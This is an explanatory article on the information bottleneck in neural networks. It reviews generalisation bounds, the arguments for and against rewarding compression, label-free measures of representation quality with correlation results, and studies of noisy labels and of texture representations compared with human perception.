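The constant output is best for any β below 1, and the species is best for any β above 1. The layer with the blanks is never the single best option, so varying β does not produce a gradual trade-off. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves that this happens whenever the input determines the category. It also shows that the successive layers of an error-free classifier cannot strictly trade prediction against compression, since they must all carry the full category information.

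#### Arguments for rewarding compression

*Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Tishby and Zaslavsky, 2015) made the original case for simpler representations. The raw input carries at least as much category information as any hidden layer, but it is too complex to learn from a limited number of examples. A simpler representation takes fewer examples to cover. If a readout treats every activity pattern as unrelated to the others, it has to be trained on all eight photographs to learn their labels from the layer that outputs their numbers, but on only one cat and one dog to learn them from the layer that outputs the species.

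Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues later conjectured a formula for the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's loss on new data and on its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap for n training examples would be at most

√{[2^I(S;R) + ln(2/δ)] / (2n)}

With 50,000 examples, the limit is about 0.10 for 10 bits of input information but more than 3 for 20 bits, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The conjecture also fails for trained networks because it assumes the layers are fixed before the training data are seen. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues constructed a counterexample in which the layers memorise the training labels. Such a layer can look highly compressed and still fail on new inputs.

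Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, proved a bound that allows for training. Its main factor is

√{[I(S;R|Y) + I(encoder; training set)] / n}

Kawaguchi and colleagues' bound on the generalisation gap has two terms. The first increases only with unnecessary detail, so a layer can keep all its category information without increasing it. The second measures how much the encoder, the part of the network up to that layer, depends on the particular training set, and so reflects memorisation. In many of their experiments, networks with more unnecessary information had larger generalisation gaps. However, they describe compression as one way to control the gap, "not the only or necessary way".

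The encoder term may matter more than the layer. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) prove that this term is at most the number of bits needed to describe the network's weights. To measure a related quantity, they train on a growing part of the data, add up the losses on each next block of labels, and subtract the final network's loss on all the labels. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this quantity's correlation with the generalisation gap was above 0.9. The result is evidence for making the weights compact, which can be done without making the representation compact.

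#### Arguments against

Amjad and Geiger argue that the objective is unsuitable for training noise-free networks. I(S;R) is typically infinite for continuous inputs and changes only in jumps for a finite set of inputs, so it provides no useful gradient for training. They attribute the success of training methods based on the bottleneck to changes that avoid these problems, such as adding noise or replacing the objective.

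Even where the objective is finite, it does not favour simple or robust features. The ordered and scrambled layers have the same I(S;R) and I(Y;R), so the objective is equal for both at every value of β. Compression can also remove information that another task needs. If half of the cats and half of the dogs are black, a layer that outputs only the species carries no information about colour.

The mixed experimental results on compression and accuracy also count against rewarding compression. *Conjugate Learning Theory* (2026) concludes that these results undermine the information bottleneck as a causal explanation of generalisation. *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) responds to the same results with a modified objective, which shows a compression phase in many cases where the standard objective does not.

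Compression is therefore easier to justify as a training aid than as part of a finished layer's score. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* acknowledges that compression may improve generalisation or robustness even when the input determines the category, but recommends a different objective for controlling it. When scoring a layer, one can report I(S;R|Y) separately if a stated noise model or level of rounding makes it meaningful.

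### Measures that need no labels

Labels are expensive, so researchers have proposed judging a layer by the geometry of its activities alone. Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, tested such measures on 260 vision models. They compared each measure with the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the model's last layer before the output. Three of the measures are:

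- **Intrinsic dimension** estimates how many numbers it takes to describe the activities locally. For each example, one divides the distance to the second-nearest neighbour by the distance to the nearest. The estimate is one over the average logarithm of this ratio.
- **RankMe** estimates how many directions the activities spread over. It is the exponential of the entropy of the normalised singular values, so four equally strong directions give a value of 4.
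- **Self-Cluster** is 0 if the activities, scaled to equal length, are spread evenly over a sphere and 1 if they all coincide.

The table gives the rank correlation of each measure with accuracy across the models.

| Dataset | Intrinsic dimension | RankMe | Self-Cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | −0.60 | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| ImageNet (objects) | −0.63 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | −0.37 | 0.38 | −0.30 |
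| Flowers-102 (flowers) | −0.76 | 0.09 | −0.26 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | −0.18 | 0.46 | −0.27 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | −0.21 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Lower intrinsic dimension correlated with higher accuracy on all six datasets, but only weakly for scenes and satellite images. The results also varied widely between types of model. Among ResNets, intrinsic dimension had no significant correlation with accuracy on four of the datasets. Within a single architecture, RankMe predicted accuracy much better than it did across architectures, with significant correlations in 23 of 24 comparisons. Self-Cluster was a strong predictor of accuracy on five datasets for models trained without labels, but not for models trained with them.

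Label-free measures such as intrinsic dimension and RankMe cannot replace I(Y;R), because they give a layer the same score whatever the category is. A layer has only one intrinsic dimension, though it can carry a lot of information about the species in a photograph and none about the time of day. Arputharaj and colleagues suggest that RankMe cannot distinguish useful variation from noise. Adding units that contain only random noise would raise RankMe without adding any category information. Label-free measures are better suited to narrowing down a long list of similar models before collecting labels. The study used linear accuracy as its standard, so it does not show how well these measures track category information.

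Umar and colleagues instead compare two layers using a measure called information imbalance. For each example, they find the nearest neighbour in layer A and look up its rank among that example's neighbours in layer B. They scale the average rank so that 0 means A's neighbours are also neighbours in B, and 1 means the layers are unrelated. If A predicts B better than B predicts A, they call A more informative.

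Researchers trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 after replacing some of the training labels with random ones. In networks with few parameters, moderately noisy labels produced slightly more informative hidden layers than clean labels did. In very large networks, the hidden layers were almost equally informative, but the networks trained on noisy labels still made more errors. The difference appeared in the ten outputs just before they are converted into probabilities. The hidden layer predicted these outputs much less well after training on noisy labels.

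Umar and colleagues call this a loss of information between the two layers. But the hidden layer determines the ten outputs exactly, so the imbalance shows that the last step rearranges distances. It does not measure how much category information that step loses. The result is consistent with a decoding problem, in which the hidden layer still separates the digits but the final step has learned some wrong labels. Training a new readout on correct labels would test this explanation directly. Both architectures were simple, and Umar and colleagues have not yet tried larger datasets or transformers.

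### Agreement with human perception

When people supply the labels, category information measures how well a layer reflects human distinctions. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* uses it this way, scoring each layer by the information between 47 texture classes and the clusters formed from the layer's texture statistics. Human annotators had assigned the classes, such as "striped" and "bumpy". All twelve networks had learned to recognise objects rather than textures.

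Even the best layers reached only about 2.7 of the possible 5.5 bits, though the clustering may account for part of the shortfall. The study then tested whether networks with higher texture scores also resemble human and animal vision in other ways. It used Brain-Score, a set of benchmarks for how well a network predicts brain activity and human behaviour in object recognition.

The correlations between each network's best texture score and seven Brain-Score measures ranged from −0.03 to −0.26, and none was significant. Networks with more information about human texture labels therefore did not agree more closely with human or animal object recognition. But twelve networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. For the overall Brain-Score, the correlation was −0.13, with an approximate 95% confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.48. Five of the networks are versions of ResNet and three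 are versions of DenseNet, so the sample contains fewer than twelve independent designs.
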